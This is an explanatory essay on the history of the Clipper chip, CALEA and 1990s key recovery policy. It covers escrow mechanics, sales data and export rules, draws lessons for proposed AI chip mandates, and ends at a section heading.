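# Why the Clipper chip failed in the market while CALEA was imposed on telephone carriers, and what this means for AI hardware mandates

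## What were the Clipper chip and CALEA, and what did each ask for?

The Clipper chip was a telephone encryption chip that the United States government designed and announced in April 1993. It scrambled conversations so that eavesdroppers could not follow them, but two government offices each kept half of a spare key, and an agency with a wiretap order could obtain both halves and listen. Few people bought Clipper devices. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), which Congress passed in October 1994, requires all telephone companies to build their networks so that they can carry out lawful wiretaps. Both measures grew out of the fear that new technology would end wiretapping. Lawmakers who now want security features in AI chips face a similar choice between offering a feature and requiring it.

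### Why wiretapping became harder

For most of the twentieth century, wiretapping posed little technical difficulty. The House Judiciary Committee's *Telecommunications Carrier Assistance to the Government* (1994), the report on the CALEA bill, described fixed-line networks as having natural access points where police could isolate a suspect's calls with little help from the company. Police settled any problems with the one local monopoly. After the break-up of the Bell system, AT&T's national telephone monopoly, police had to deal with many more companies, and new services created more technical obstacles. Call forwarding could send a call somewhere the tap did not reach. Optical fibre carried many conversations in one combined digital signal, so the suspect's conversation had to be extracted. Cellular systems could handle only a limited number of intercepts at once. The FBI had been worrying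 about these problems since the mid-1980s, according to GAO's *Advanced Communications Technologies Pose Wiretapping Challenges* (1992), a study by the auditing office of Congress.

The law also left unclear how much help telephone companies had to give with wiretaps. In 1970 a federal appeals court held that they had no duty to help, and Congress quickly responded by requiring companies served with an order to provide the necessary "technical assistance". But the committee pointed out that no court had ever decided whether a company also had to design its network so that a tap would work.

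The FBI gave Congress details of 183 cases in which police had run into technical obstacles. In 54 of them, the largest group, cellular systems had run out of ports for intercepts. In another 33, police could not capture the dialled digits while recording the sound. Outsiders could not check these cases because the FBI supplied the details on the understanding that Congress would not publish them. A coalition of civil liberties groups, telephone companies and computer companies had earlier doubted that the problem was serious, in an analysis that Leahy (1992) placed in the Congressional Record in *Administration's Digital Telephony Proposal*. The coalition counted only 856 court-authorised taps on the content of calls in 1991, against more than 138 million telephone lines, and maintained that no tap had yet failed because of equipment design, as distinct from a shortage of capacity.

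The two accounts are closer than they look, since the FBI's largest category was a shortage of capacity, but most of the 183 cases were of other kinds. GAO interviewed telephone companies, switch manufacturers and the FBI. It found real difficulties with call forwarding, fibre and digital lines, but also found that the FBI had not properly defined what it needed. By August 1994 the telephone industry's chief spokesman had conceded that some new services would probably defeat wiretaps. So the problem was real, but it had affected few cases and was partly a prediction.

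Encryption raised a different worry, that a wiretap could work perfectly and still pick up only noise. Encrypting a call scrambles it with a secret number, the key, so that only someone who has the key can restore it. American businesses had had a government-approved method, the Data Encryption Standard (DES), since 1977, and in 1992 AT&T announced a telephone device that used it. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) records that this was the first encrypted telephone marketed by a major corporation, and that the government's own later encryption standard was partly meant to prevent a mass market for such devices.

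In May 1992 the FBI (1992) proposed its first bill to secure continued police access to the content of communications. The bill covered almost every operator of a communications system, but the coalition noted that encryption would make intercepted messages harder to understand, a problem the bill did not address and could not fix. Senator Patrick Leahy, who chaired the subcommittee concerned, believed that the government also wanted "trap doors" in encryption. He treated the two requests separately, telling the Senate that he would work with the FBI on access to telephone networks but had no intention of forcing businesses to make their computer systems vulnerable.

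### How a Clipper call worked

The government's answer to encryption was key escrow, in which a third party holds a copy of an encryption key so that an authorised government agency can decrypt. President Clinton directed the Attorney General to "request" that makers of encrypting communications hardware install the new Clipper chip (White House, *Public Encryption Management*, 1993). The accompanying statement called the programme voluntary and promised that the government would buy several thousand devices. On the same day, AT&T announced that it would put the chip into its secure telephones (press release forwarded by Banisar, *AT&T Press Release on Clipper*, 1993).

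The fullest public account of the system is *Key Escrowing Today* (September 1994), written by two people who took part in it. Dorothy Denning was a computer scientist whom the government had invited to review the classified design, and Miles Smid managed the escrow programme at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. The paper is a good guide to how the system worked, but it expressly does not assess how well the safeguards would hold.

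Both callers needed a device containing the chip. AT&T's version plugged in between the handset and the base of an ordinary telephone, and the user pressed a button to switch it on. The two devices then agreed on a new 80-bit key for that call, known as the session key. They exchanged only public values, so an eavesdropper could not work out the key. The chips used the session key to scramble and unscramble the speech with Skipjack, a National Security Agency (NSA) cipher whose keys were 24 bits longer than those of DES.

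Up to this point the device was an ordinary encrypted telephone. What made it an escrow device was a block of 128 bits that each chip had to transmit before the conversation could start, the Law Enforcement Access Field. Every chip carried a serial number, a key of its own (the device key) and a family key that it shared with other chips. It built the field in two layers:

*field = E(family key)[ E(device key)[session key] + serial number + check pattern ]*

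Here E(k)[x] means x encrypted under the key k, and the plus signs join the pieces end to end: 80 bits for the encrypted session key, 32 for the serial number and 16 for the check pattern. The session key was therefore sent with the call, encrypted twice. The receiving chip could not extract the session key from the field. It could only test whether the check pattern was valid, and refuse to proceed if it was not.

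When the government programmed a chip, it also split the device key into two 80-bit components, using an operation called exclusive-or. Combining the components bit by bit restored the device key, while either one alone was useless. One component went to each of two escrow agents. In the Department of Justice's *Attorney General Makes Key Escrow Encryption Announcements* (1994), Janet Reno named them as NIST and a division of the Treasury, both parts of the executive branch. An agency that wanted to listen then had to go through these steps:

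1. It obtained legal authority for the wiretap, normally a court order, and recorded the scrambled call.
2. It ran the recording through a special decryption machine, which held the family key and could remove the outer layer of the field to reveal the chip's serial number.
3. It sent both escrow agents a written request giving the serial number and the source and duration of its legal authority. A government lawyer on the case had to confirm that the wiretap was authorised.
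4. Officers from each escrow agent brought their component on a disk. The machine combined the two into the device key, used that to recover the session key, and used the session key to decrypt the conversation.

Both callers used the same session key, so an agency with the key to the suspect's chip could hear both sides. The agency had to erase the device key when its authority to tap expired. Denning and Smid gave a target of two hours for the whole procedure in a later, automated version. When they wrote, the escrow agents had not yet released a key component for a real case.

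The check pattern was meant to stop a user from sending a false field to a genuine Clipper device. Because it was short, a sender could try random fields until one passed, as the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed on a prototype card with a related chip. Denning and Smid put the time needed at about 42 minutes, which is too long for a telephone call but possible for e-mail. They were less concerned about people who avoided Clipper altogether, since anyone determined to escape government access could use other encryption with a like-minded partner. This was a large concession, because it meant the escrow system could reach only people who had chosen to use it.

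NIST's *Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994) made use of the devices voluntary, even for unclassified government work, and applied only to telephone systems, including fax and modem traffic. The White House had at first not ruled out restricting other encryption by law if escrow did not succeed. In its notice approving the standard, NIST (1994) reported that the administration would not propose such legislation.

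Key recovery is a later and broader term for ways of letting someone other than the user regain a key. Companies, rather than the government, would often run such a scheme, and it need not involve a special chip. The commercial reasoning appears in the National Research Council's *Needs for Access to Encrypted Information* (1996), which separates the government's need for access from two others. An employer may need a file that an absent employee has encrypted, and a user may lose a key and want a spare. Both needs arise mainly with stored files, since few people want a spare key to a telephone call that has ended.

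### What CALEA requires of carriers

CALEA put its duties on carriers. A carrier is a company that runs a public telephone or data network and falls under the Act. The U.S. Congress, in the *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (1994), defined the group as common carriers for hire, which serve the public at large, together with mobile telephone companies. It also allowed the Federal Communications Commission to add any service that had come to replace a substantial part of local telephone service. Section 103 requires each carrier to ensure that its equipment can do four things:

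1. isolate all the calls and messages of a targeted subscriber within its service area, and let the government intercept them without picking up anyone else's;
2. isolate "call-identifying information", meaning the dialling and signalling data that show where a communication comes from and where it goes, so far as the carrier can reasonably obtain it;
3. deliver both to the government in a form that it can transmit to a place away from the carrier's premises;
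4. do all this unobtrusively, with little disturbance to service, while protecting the privacy and security of communications that the government has no authority to intercept.

These duties concern what carriers must be technically able to do. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2004) explains that the Act gave the government no new authority to wiretap, and an agency still needs a court order or other lawful authorisation. Under section 105, the police need an employee of the carrier to activate any tap inside its switching premises. Congress also forbade law enforcement agencies to dictate any specific design. The Act covered manufacturers of switching equipment indirectly, by requiring them to supply carriers with the necessary features at a reasonable charge.

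Section 103 has two limits that matter for the comparison with Clipper, and both came out of the bargaining over the bill. First, its four duties do not apply to information services, which the House Judiciary Committee said included e-mail providers, online services such as CompuServe and America Online, and internet service providers. These companies had to cooperate with wiretap orders, but they did not have to design their systems in advance to allow wiretaps. Second, a carrier must decrypt a customer's communication only if the carrier provided the encryption and has the information needed to decrypt it. A carrier that sells encryption but keeps no key therefore has no duty to decrypt its customers' communications.

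The table puts the two efforts side by side in time.

| Date | Concern | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1992 | Networks | The FBI proposes its wiretap access bill | FBI |
| 1992 | Encryption | AT&T announces a telephone device using DES | National Research Council |
| April 1993 | Encryption | The White House announces the Clipper chip | White House |
| February 1994 | Encryption | The Attorney General names the escrow agents; NIST adopts the standard, although nearly all written comments opposed it | Department of Justice; National Research Council |
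| March and August 1994 | Networks | House and Senate subcommittees hold joint hearings on wiretap access | House Judiciary Committee |
| October 1994 | Networks | CALEA becomes law | U.S. Congress |
| September 1995 | Encryption | NIST holds workshops on escrow in software and on easier export for escrowed products | National Research Council |
| March 1998 | Networks | The Inspector General reports that carriers have not yet modified any equipment under CALEA | Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General |
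| October 1998 | Networks | The four-year transition period in the House bill runs out | House Judiciary Committee |
| March 2000 | Networks | The Inspector General reports that the FBI has agreed to pay $101.8 million for interception software from one manufacturer, Nortel | Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General |

### Two requests of different kinds

Suppose that in 1999 the police had a court order against a suspect whose carrier complied fully with CALEA. If the suspect made an ordinary call, the carrier would isolate it and give the police the sound and the number dialled. If the suspect used a Clipper telephone, the carrier would only have to pass on the number and the scrambled speech, and the police would need the escrow agents' help to unscramble it. If the suspect used a telephone with DES, the carrier's duty would be the same, but the police would have no way to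 understand the speech.

CALEA and Clipper dealt with successive stages of the same wiretap. The White House's instructions for decrypting a Clipper call began with tapping the line and recording it, so they relied on the access that CALEA was meant to preserve. That access was inside the network, on carrier equipment that the customer neither chose nor saw, whereas Clipper concerned encryption that users chose and operated at the two ends of a call. A customer could avoid Clipper by not buying a Clipper telephone, but could avoid CALEA only by giving up the public telephone network. Customers who stayed on the network could still encrypt their calls.

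The government made Clipper voluntary and CALEA mandatory, but it also asked different things of different groups. Clipper depended on manufacturers building a device and millions of buyers preferring it to the alternatives, whereas CALEA required a limited set of licensed companies to alter their own switches. Congress never passed a law requiring users to escrow their keys, so the two cases cannot by themselves show how much of the difference in outcome came from compulsion.

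## Why did so few people buy Clipper devices?

AT&T was the only company to bring out a full product built around the Clipper chip, a paperback-sized box called the Telephone Security Device 3600 (TSD-3600). AT&T had first designed it without escrow. According to Gizmodo's *The short life and humiliating death of the clipper chip* (2023), AT&T announced it in 1992 at $1,295 and aimed it at business executives who made sensitive calls. This original version digitised the caller's voice, encrypted it with DES and sent it down an ordinary telephone line to a second box, which reversed the process.

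### How the DES model became the Clipper model

Officials were planning to put Clipper into the TSD-3600 before President Clinton took office. EPIC's *The Clipper Papers*, an index of documents that a privacy group obtained from the government, lists an FBI memo of December 1992 on using Clipper in the second phase of the device's production. In February 1993 the FBI's director, William Sessions, sent the White House a briefing on the plan, *Clipper Encryption* (Sessions 1993). He expected AT&T to have made 10,000 devices with DES by 1 April. He proposed that the government buy 9,000 devices at about $1,000 each, or $9 million, most likely with money from a Justice Department fund of forfeited assets. Police agencies working together on drug cases could also use the devices to talk securely, and the secure telephones they already had cost about $2,000. The government was therefore going to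 be by far the largest customer before the public had heard of Clipper.

Matt Blaze, who worked at AT&T's Bell Laboratories at the time, later described the purchase as the government's incentive for AT&T to cooperate. *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011) reports that AT&T recalled the DES model, which quickly disappeared from the market.

The replacement came late. In the press release that Banisar forwarded, AT&T promised Clipper devices by the end of June 1993, but in August it still had no chips. *AT&T DES vs. Clipper phone security products* (1993), an unsigned mailing-list post about conversations with AT&T staff, reports that they blamed the chip's manufacturer. Meanwhile, AT&T was selling the box with two encryption methods of its own, one for export and one for American customers only, and buyers could pay extra to exchange it for a Clipper model later. The staff insisted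 that AT&T would keep selling the versions without Clipper, and said its willingness to sell Clipper models depended on whether the market accepted them.

AT&T therefore ended up offering the same device with and without escrow. The Clipper-only model went mainly to the government. Model F had AT&T's exportable cipher, Model P added a stronger one for domestic use, and Model S had both plus Clipper. Blaze writes in the caption to a photograph of the circuit board, *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*, that the exportable cipher had a 40-bit key and had been described as embarrassingly weak. The domestic cipher had a 56-bit key, the same length as DES.

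### A standard that nobody had to use

The administration hoped to make Clipper the market's default without compelling anyone to buy it. It relied mainly on a federal purchasing standard, FIPS 185. Federal agencies that wanted to encrypt unclassified information were supposed to use DES, and needed a formal waiver to buy anything else. NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) removed the waiver requirement for escrowed encryption, so agencies could specify it in contracts if they chose. NIST expected agencies to adopt escrow gradually, as they replaced old equipment, and predicted that the extra cost would be negligible.

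Officials hoped private buyers would follow the government's lead. Raymond Kammer, NIST's deputy director, told a House panel in 1994 that government use might lower prices enough to make Clipper telephones attractive to the public, and that citizens might also want one for talking to government agencies. NetSurfer's *Clipper Costing / NSA ATM Crypto Venture* (1994), a mailing-list post, reproduces the *Infosecurity News* report of this testimony. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes another hope, that a good escrowed product would reduce demand for encryption the police could not read.

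The plan depended on a large government order, a falling price and private buyers who cared about communicating with the government. The government ordered only 9,000 devices, less than 4 per cent of the 250,000 that AT&T estimated as the market for Clipper telephones. The price did not fall either. *Big Brother Calling* (Garfinkel, 1995), a review in the September 1995 issue of *Wired*, listed the model with all three ciphers at $1,295, the same price AT&T had asked for the DES version three years earlier.

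A Senate subcommittee asked whether the government would abandon Clipper if it failed in the private market. NIST replied in its *Responses to Questions from the Senate Subcommittee on Technology and the Law* (1994) that the standard protected federal information well and should stay in force no matter how few private buyers adopted it. This was a reasonable defence of Clipper as a purchasing standard but a weak defence of it as a wiretapping policy, because it reached only people who chose escrow. NIST withdrew the standard as obsolete in October 2015.

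### How many devices AT&T sold

Two sales figures are useful, though neither is audited. The earlier comes from Justice Department officials quoted in the July/August 1994 issue of *Infosecurity News*. They put commercial sales of Clipper devices at more than 1,000 since late 1993, and government purchases at another 9,000. The 9,000 figure matches the one in the FBI's February 1993 plan, so the officials may have been counting orders rather than deliveries.

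The later figure comes from the National Research Council, which reported that AT&T had sold 10,000 to 15,000 units by early 1996, citing AT&T's product literature and a contact in the company. This total covers all four models then on sale, with and without escrow. The council gave no breakdown, but it said the Clipper-only model had gone primarily to the US government.

If both figures are right, the government's 9,000 devices made up between 60 and 90 per cent of everything AT&T sold. AT&T also told Garfinkel that its customers were mostly federal, state and local governments. Blaze writes in a caption that the federal government was the device's only major customer and that most of its units sat unopened in storage for more than ten years. He gives no source for the claim about storage, and Crypto Museum's *AT&T TSD-3600-E*, which repeats it, relies on him.

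The escrow offices were far too large for so few sales. NIST had estimated that they would cost $14 million to set up and $16 million a year to run. For 10,000 to 15,000 devices, the running cost alone comes to about $1,070 to $1,600 per device each year, roughly the price of the device. Steve Walker, who ran the security company Trusted Information Systems, made a similar point in 1994 with more generous assumptions. He assumed that AT&T would sell its 250,000 telephones, that the police would tap them as rarely as other telephones, and that escrow would cost only $6 million a year. He calculated that there would be 2.5 Clipper wiretaps a year, costing $2.4 million each.

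Blaze wrote his paper on the weakness in the escrow feature in April 1994. The *New York Times* received a copy in May and put the story on its front page. The officials' figures date from about the same time, when Clipper devices had been on sale for roughly half a year and had little more than 1,000 commercial buyers. At that rate AT&T would have needed more than a century to sell 250,000. Sales might still have picked up, since new products often start slowly, but there was little commercial demand for the news to reduce. The weakness also gave ordinary customers little reason to stay away, because it threatened the government's access to calls and left their protection against eavesdroppers intact. Blaze thinks key escrow would probably have failed without his paper, though the paper may have hastened its end.

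### What the public objected to

NIST received 320 written comments on the proposed standard: 22 from government organisations, 22 from industry organisations and 276 from individuals. Nearly all those from industry and individuals were hostile, but many came through a campaign by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group. EFF had issued a "call for action" asking people to e-mail their objections (EFF 1993), and it forwarded 225 of the 298 comments from outside government. NIST found that more than 80 per cent of these 298 comments repeated EFF's points.

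The table gives NIST's counts for the main objections. The first five rows are points that EFF had also made.

| Objection | Industry organisations (of 22) | Individuals (of 276) |
|---|---|---|
| NIST proposed the standard without details of the escrow system | 19 | 213 |
| The encryption algorithm is secret | 15 | 193 |
| Escrow may infringe individual rights | 10 | 199 |
| Encryption policy should come first | 8 | 181 |
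| The government should guarantee that it will not ban other encryption | 5 | 200 |
| The standard will hurt American firms in foreign markets | 8 | 28 |
| The standard meets no user need | 4 | 17 |
| Software would be more useful than a chip | 4 | 7 |
| The system or its equipment may cost too much | 2 | 9 |

The individual column falls from about 200 on EFF's points to fewer than 30 after them, so it mostly measures how well EFF's campaign worked. The industry column is a better guide to what potential makers and corporate buyers thought. Their most common complaints were that the government would not say who would hold the keys, under what procedures, or how the cipher worked. NIST replied that the Attorney General was responsible for the first two matters. It kept the cipher secret, it explained, because anyone who knew how it worked could build a device that used it without the escrow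 feature.

The general public disliked the idea too. Time (1994) reported a poll of 1,000 Americans in which two-thirds said the privacy of phone calls mattered more than police being able to tap them. After the pollsters described Clipper, 80 per cent of all respondents opposed it. Most had probably not heard of the chip before, so the 80 per cent partly reflects how the pollsters described it. The poll is also weak evidence about sales, since very few respondents can have been considering spending $1,295 on any telephone encryptor.

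### The chance of reaching another device

Both callers needed a device, so its value to a buyer depended on how many other people had one. If *N* devices are scattered at random among *L* telephone lines, with no more than one per line, the chance that a randomly chosen line has one is *N/L*, and an owner who calls lines at random will need *L/N* calls on average to reach another device. The United States had about 138 million telephone lines in 1991. The last column of the table assumes ten calls a day.

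| Devices in use | Chance that a random line has one | Average wait at ten calls a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (low estimate of sales) | 1 in 13,800 | 3.8 years |
| 15,000 (high estimate of sales) | 1 in 9,200 | 2.5 years |
| 250,000 (AT&T's estimated market) | 1 in 550 | 55 days |
| 25 million (Walker's hypothetical mass market) | 1 in 5.5 | about half a day |

For a call between two lines chosen at random, the chance that both have a device is *N/L* squared, which at actual sales levels is between 1 in 190 million and 1 in 85 million. Each box served a single telephone, so the chances are lower if we count telephones instead of lines. With Walker's rough figure of 500 million telephones in the country, an owner's chance of reaching a device on a random call falls to between 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 33,000.

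These estimates also assume, too optimistically, that every device was in use and that any two could work together. If Blaze is right about the storerooms, most of the government's devices were never connected to a phone line. The National Research Council described the models as interoperable because two devices would negotiate a cipher that both had. But according to its own list, a Clipper-only box had no cipher in common with Models F and P, so it could have an encrypted conversation only with another Clipper box.

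People don't call each other at random, so two offices that spoke every day could buy a pair of devices for about $2,600 and benefit even if nobody else bought one. That left room for a small market in matched pairs, which is roughly what AT&T found. For Clipper to become the market default, however, people had to buy a device in the hope that strangers would do the same. Kammer tried to get round this by suggesting that citizens would want to reach government agencies, but 9,000 government devices would have covered only about one line in 15,000, even if all of them had been plugged in.

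The government did much better where it could equip a whole network itself. The NSA asked suppliers for 750,000 Fortezza cards, which put a related escrow chip into computers, for a Defense Department messaging system. The department did not have to persuade each user that enough others would join. The order was more than 80 times the size of the telephone purchase, although in 1996 the National Research Council still described the deliveries as planned.

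### Would people have bought the same box without escrow?

The need for a second device and the price would have held back an ordinary DES telephone just as much, though officials and critics often discussed the price as if it were a cost of escrow. Crypto Museum's *Clipper Chip* gives the chip's initial price as $16 blank and $26 programmed. *Re: Seeking Clipper/Telephone Cost Estimates* (Adam, 1994) quotes a correspondent who also put it at $26, in lots of 10,000, compared with the $10 that a private developer claimed it would charge for a similar chip without the wiretap feature. He also remembered a later price of $15 but could not find the source. At $26, escrow added $16 to a device that sold for $1,295, or just over 1 per cent. That difference would have mattered in a cheap mass-market product, but it cannot explain why businesses refused to buy a $1,295 device.

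Accounts differ on how well the device worked. *Response to NAS Crypto Questions* (Shostack, 1994) describes a demonstration at a hackers' conference where the owners struggled to make a pair connect and the sound was very weak. Garfinkel found the sound generally clear and praised the engineering, though he too noticed a delay like that of an old transatlantic call. Either way, the device was much the same with or without Clipper.

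The secret algorithm does not seem to be a better explanation, although many of the industry comments mentioned it. AT&T's own two ciphers were also secret, and less was known about them. Outside experts had at least reviewed Skipjack and found no shortcut for breaking it in the limited time they had. A customer who refused Clipper because its algorithm was secret could not consistently have bought Model F or P instead. AT&T no longer sold a telephone that used DES, the public alternative.

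Blaze puts more weight on the cost of requiring special hardware at all. By the 1990s, he argues, software could encrypt communications at almost no extra cost per user, while Clipper required a special chip, and the market would never have accepted that. The argument is strong for computers. Senator Patty Murray told NIST that in February 1994 she had downloaded an Austrian DES program from the internet in her office, and that a trade association knew of at least 120 similar programs worldwide. The argument is weaker for the telephones that Clipper was made for. An ordinary telephone had no processor to run a program, so encrypting its calls took extra hardware whatever the cipher. Cheap software helps explain why Clipper was unlikely to spread from telephones to computers, but not why so few businesses bought the TSD-3600.

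CPSR (1993), an association of computer professionals, thought it unlikely that anyone outside the United States would buy security products to which the American government held the keys. NIST also did not expect foreign governments to become a major market, but believed that some private customers would care more about other threats. It gave the example of a pay-television company, which wants to stop people watching without paying and has little to fear from American intelligence. No figures for sales abroad separate Clipper from the other models. The nearest evidence is in *Cryptography in the 1990s*, a chapter of Diffie and Landau's history of wiretapping and encryption, which reports that most of the TSD-3600s in existence in 1994 were either Clipper models bought by the FBI or export models with weak encryption. If so, some customers may have preferred weak encryption without escrow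 to strong encryption with it, or they may have bought what AT&T could most easily ship.

The remaining explanations are distrust of escrow and a general lack of interest in encrypted telephones. AT&T evidently did not think escrow would attract customers. Its product literature did not feature the Clipper chip, and the National Research Council observed that buyers would have to know enough to ask about it. Shostack noticed that the manual never mentioned Clipper but disclaimed responsibility if the government tapped the telephone.

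The models without escrow also sold poorly, though they came from the same company in the same box, which suggests that distrust was not the main obstacle. Officials had counted roughly 10,000 Clipper devices by mid-1994, and the total in early 1996 was 10,000 to 15,000 devices. That leaves at most about 5,000 for all sales of the models without escrow and any Clipper devices sold after mid-1994. Even the upper limit is only 2 per cent of the market that AT&T had imagined for Clipper.

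Weak demand for encryption products therefore explains most of the low total. NIST had told the Senate that demand had been limited since 1977 and that the government had bought most of the products. NIST was defending export controls when it wrote this, whereas Blaze says those controls discouraged companies from building strong encryption into ordinary products at all. Both accounts could be true. Distrust of escrow reduced Clipper's sales further by turning industry and the public against the one product that the government was prepared to subsidise. It is impossible to measure by how much, because the fair comparison is with the original DES model, which had a public cipher and no escrow, and AT&T withdrew that model before many customers could choose between the two.

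## Why did industry key recovery fail, and why was it never made compulsory?

When few people bought Clipper devices, the Clinton administration used export controls to try to get spare keys into products that companies already wanted to sell. Americans could use encryption of any strength at home, but the State Department generally allowed companies to export it only with keys of up to 40 bits. *Encryption Technology* (Nunno 1998), a briefing for Congress, explains that this limit also affected products sold at home, because most companies did not want to make one product for Americans and another for foreigners. The administration therefore made key recovery a condition of export, the kind of rule that lawmakers now propose for AI chips.

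Exporters needed a higher limit on key length. In August 1995 programmers in Sweden, Britain and France showed that clusters of workstations could break Netscape's 40-bit encryption in eight days, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's *1995-97* (2005), a course history of the debate. By January 1997 a Berkeley student needed three and a half hours and 250 computers to break a 40-bit key.

In late 1995 the administration offered to allow exports of products with 56-bit encryption if spare keys were deposited with approved escrow agents. The products would also have had to reject encrypted messages from products without escrow. Companies responded coldly. By the summer of 1996 officials were using the term "key recovery", because people associated "key escrow" with keys held by the government.

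### What a company gained and gave up

Vice President Al Gore announced new terms for exporting encryption on 1 October 1996 (Commerce Department, BIS, *Statement of the Vice President*, 1996). Companies could export 56-bit products without key recovery for up to two years if they committed to building and selling products with it. Products that already had key recovery could be exported with keys of any length, and Americans would remain free to use any encryption within the United States. Trying every possible 56-bit key takes 65,536 times as long as trying every 40-bit key.

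The government granted the two years six months at a time. Two weeks before the announcement, the CIA's director explained to Gore in a memo, *Modifications to Encryption Proposal* (Deutch, 1996), how the Commerce Department would meet his request for tougher terms. The department would issue a first licence for six months, and only to a company that had submitted a detailed development plan.

The Bureau of Export Administration published the full rules in December, in *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List to the Commerce Control List* (1996). Taking part saved a company much paperwork. Previously it had needed approval for every sale of software with keys over 40 bits, according to the trade newspaper Washington Technology in June 1997. Now, after one review, it could sell a 56-bit product anywhere except seven countries, including Iran and North Korea. After the two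 years it could still service these products and apply for licences to sell more of them to existing customers.

In return, the company had to report its progress every six months, and the bureau could refuse to renew its permission if it missed its milestones. Companies complained about having to reveal so much about their future plans. The recoverable products that they promised also had to meet strict conditions. Such a product had to:

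1. refuse to encrypt anything until officials with legal authority could recover the key without the user's cooperation or knowledge;
2. attach to its output the name of the recovery agent and enough information for the agent to find the key;
3. resist attempts to disable the recovery feature, and refuse to work with products in which someone had disabled it;
4. rely on a recovery agent that the bureau had approved and that would release keys within two hours of a request.

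The agent had to give the bureau the name and social security number of everyone with access to the keys. Each person needed either a government security clearance or both a clean criminal record and a good credit check. A customer could act as its own agent, but only if the staff who held the keys were independent of the rest of the organisation and kept government requests confidential.

Software companies had hoped the rules would apply only to stored data, such as a document on a hard drive. According to *New Crypto Export Rules Monday* (1996), a news report copied to a mailing list, the bureau also insisted on key recovery for live communications, such as encrypted phone calls.

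Under this bargain, a company could start exporting 56-bit products in early 1997 once it had filed a plan for key recovery, and it did not have to deliver a recoverable product until the end of 1998. Filing a plan therefore made sense even for a company that expected no demand for key recovery.

### How far companies and customers went

The day after Gore's statement, 11 companies founded the Key Recovery Alliance to develop strong encryption that they could export. *High-Tech Leaders Join Forces to Enable International Strong Encryption* (Business Wire, 1996) lists the founders as Apple, Atalla, Digital Equipment, Groupe Bull, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, NCR, RSA, Sun, Trusted Information Systems (TIS) and the parcel company UPS. IBM's Irving Wladawsky-Berger predicted a large increase in business once companies trusted online transactions and controlled the recovery of their own keys. RSA's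 president, Jim Bidzos, sounded more resigned. "Export controls are a fact of life," he said, adding that the Alliance would at least let companies use whatever governments allowed.

In a press release quoted on the Cypherpunks mailing list, the Alliance announced on 12 December 1996 that 29 new members had brought its total to 40. In July 1998 Nunno put the membership at over 60.

The Alliance's official filings contain fewer names. Companies doing joint research could limit their potential antitrust damages by telling the government who was taking part. The Alliance's first filing, in October 1997, listed 14 companies, according to a copy posted as *KRA Dis-Trust* (1998). Only six of the 11 founders were among them. In April 1998 the Alliance added 20 more companies, including Hewlett-Packard, America Online, NEC and Toshiba, according to the Department of Justice's *Notice Pursuant to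 the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* (1998). The notice also corrected the original list, since two of the 14 had never been members, which left 32 companies. The filings probably undercount the membership, since RSA and UPS are missing from both but Nunno still names them as members.

Neither total measures how many companies were selling key recovery. The Alliance's stated purposes were to research recovery methods, make them work together and promote them, and a company could support all of these without shipping a product. The export plans are slightly better evidence, because they contained specific promises. By the administration's count, 37 companies had submitted plans after about eight months and officials had approved 32, a number that rose to about 50 by April 1998. But in those first eight months only eight companies had submitted a key recovery product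 for review, and three of the products had passed.

Some companies did build key recovery products. TIS had one by June 1997, and the software company Sterling Commerce intended to add key recovery to both of its encryption products. Netscape's chief executive, James Barksdale, strongly opposed the government's policy but credited it with pushing the industry to develop such products.

No comparable figures show how many customers switched key recovery on. The American encryption market was worth only about $300 million in 1997, according to an analyst's estimate in Washington Technology, and the government accounted for $90 million of that. In April 1998, Commerce Secretary William Daley said the administration had the right policy but conceded that it had failed to implement it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* (2001).

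The Alliance weakened gradually during 1998. In May, a larger software company, Network Associates, bought TIS, one of the Alliance's most active members. Network Associates had left the Alliance a few months earlier, after Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP, persuaded its managers to withdraw. Buying TIS made it a member again, but according to a mailing-list exchange of December 1998, it gave up TIS's leadership posts and took less part in the Alliance's work. A Department of Justice notice of March 1999 shows that the Alliance was still reporting changes in its membership in December 1998.

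### Companies wanted their files back, and the government wanted calls

Businesses had a real use for spare keys to stored files, for example if an employee died with the only key to a customer list or encrypted company files for ransom. A commercial product could provide them in three steps:

1. The product encrypts a file with a new key.
2. It encrypts that key with a recovery agent's public key, which anyone can use to lock data but not to unlock it. It stores the result with the file.
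3. If the company loses the file's key, the agent recovers it with the matching private key, which only the agent holds.

AT&T's Crypto Backup, one of the designs in *Descriptions of Key Escrow Systems* (1997), worked for documents along similar lines.

The government's requirements for key recovery were very different from those of commercial users. Eleven cryptographers and computer scientists, including Matt Blaze, compared the two in *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson et al., 1997). They found that systems built to meet one set of requirements would hardly serve the other.

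| | A company recovering its own data | A government agency |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Stored files that it cannot recreate | Stored files and live communications |
| User's knowledge | The user normally knows and often helps | The user must not find out |
| Speed | Rarely urgent | Within two hours, day or night |
| Key holder | Usually a colleague or manager who knows the user | An agent independent of the user |
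| Coverage | Only those who find it useful | Nearly everyone who uses encryption |

Business and government needs for key recovery were hardest to reconcile for live communications. If two devices lose the key to a call, they can detect the loss at once and agree on a new one. A company that wants to reread a message will already have a copy on its computers. E-mail falls in between because people both send and store it, and whether key recovery helps depends on how the system works.

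For calls, key recovery also removed a protection called forward secrecy. Devices can destroy a call's key as soon as the call ends, so that nobody can decrypt a recording later, even with stolen keys to other calls. Key recovery requires someone to keep the means of decrypting the call, so a business would take on a new risk for a feature it did not need.

As a compromise, Microsoft suggested letting customers switch key recovery on or off. Ira Rubinstein, one of its lawyers, argued in 1997 that more people would use it that way. He was probably right, but the people the FBI most wanted to listen to could switch it off. Officials answered the broader objection that criminals would avoid recoverable encryption by saying that criminals had kept using telephones despite knowing that the police could tap them. The comparison works only if recoverable encryption is as hard to avoid as the telephone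 network, but in 1997 anyone could download strong encryption without key recovery.

### The security case against key recovery

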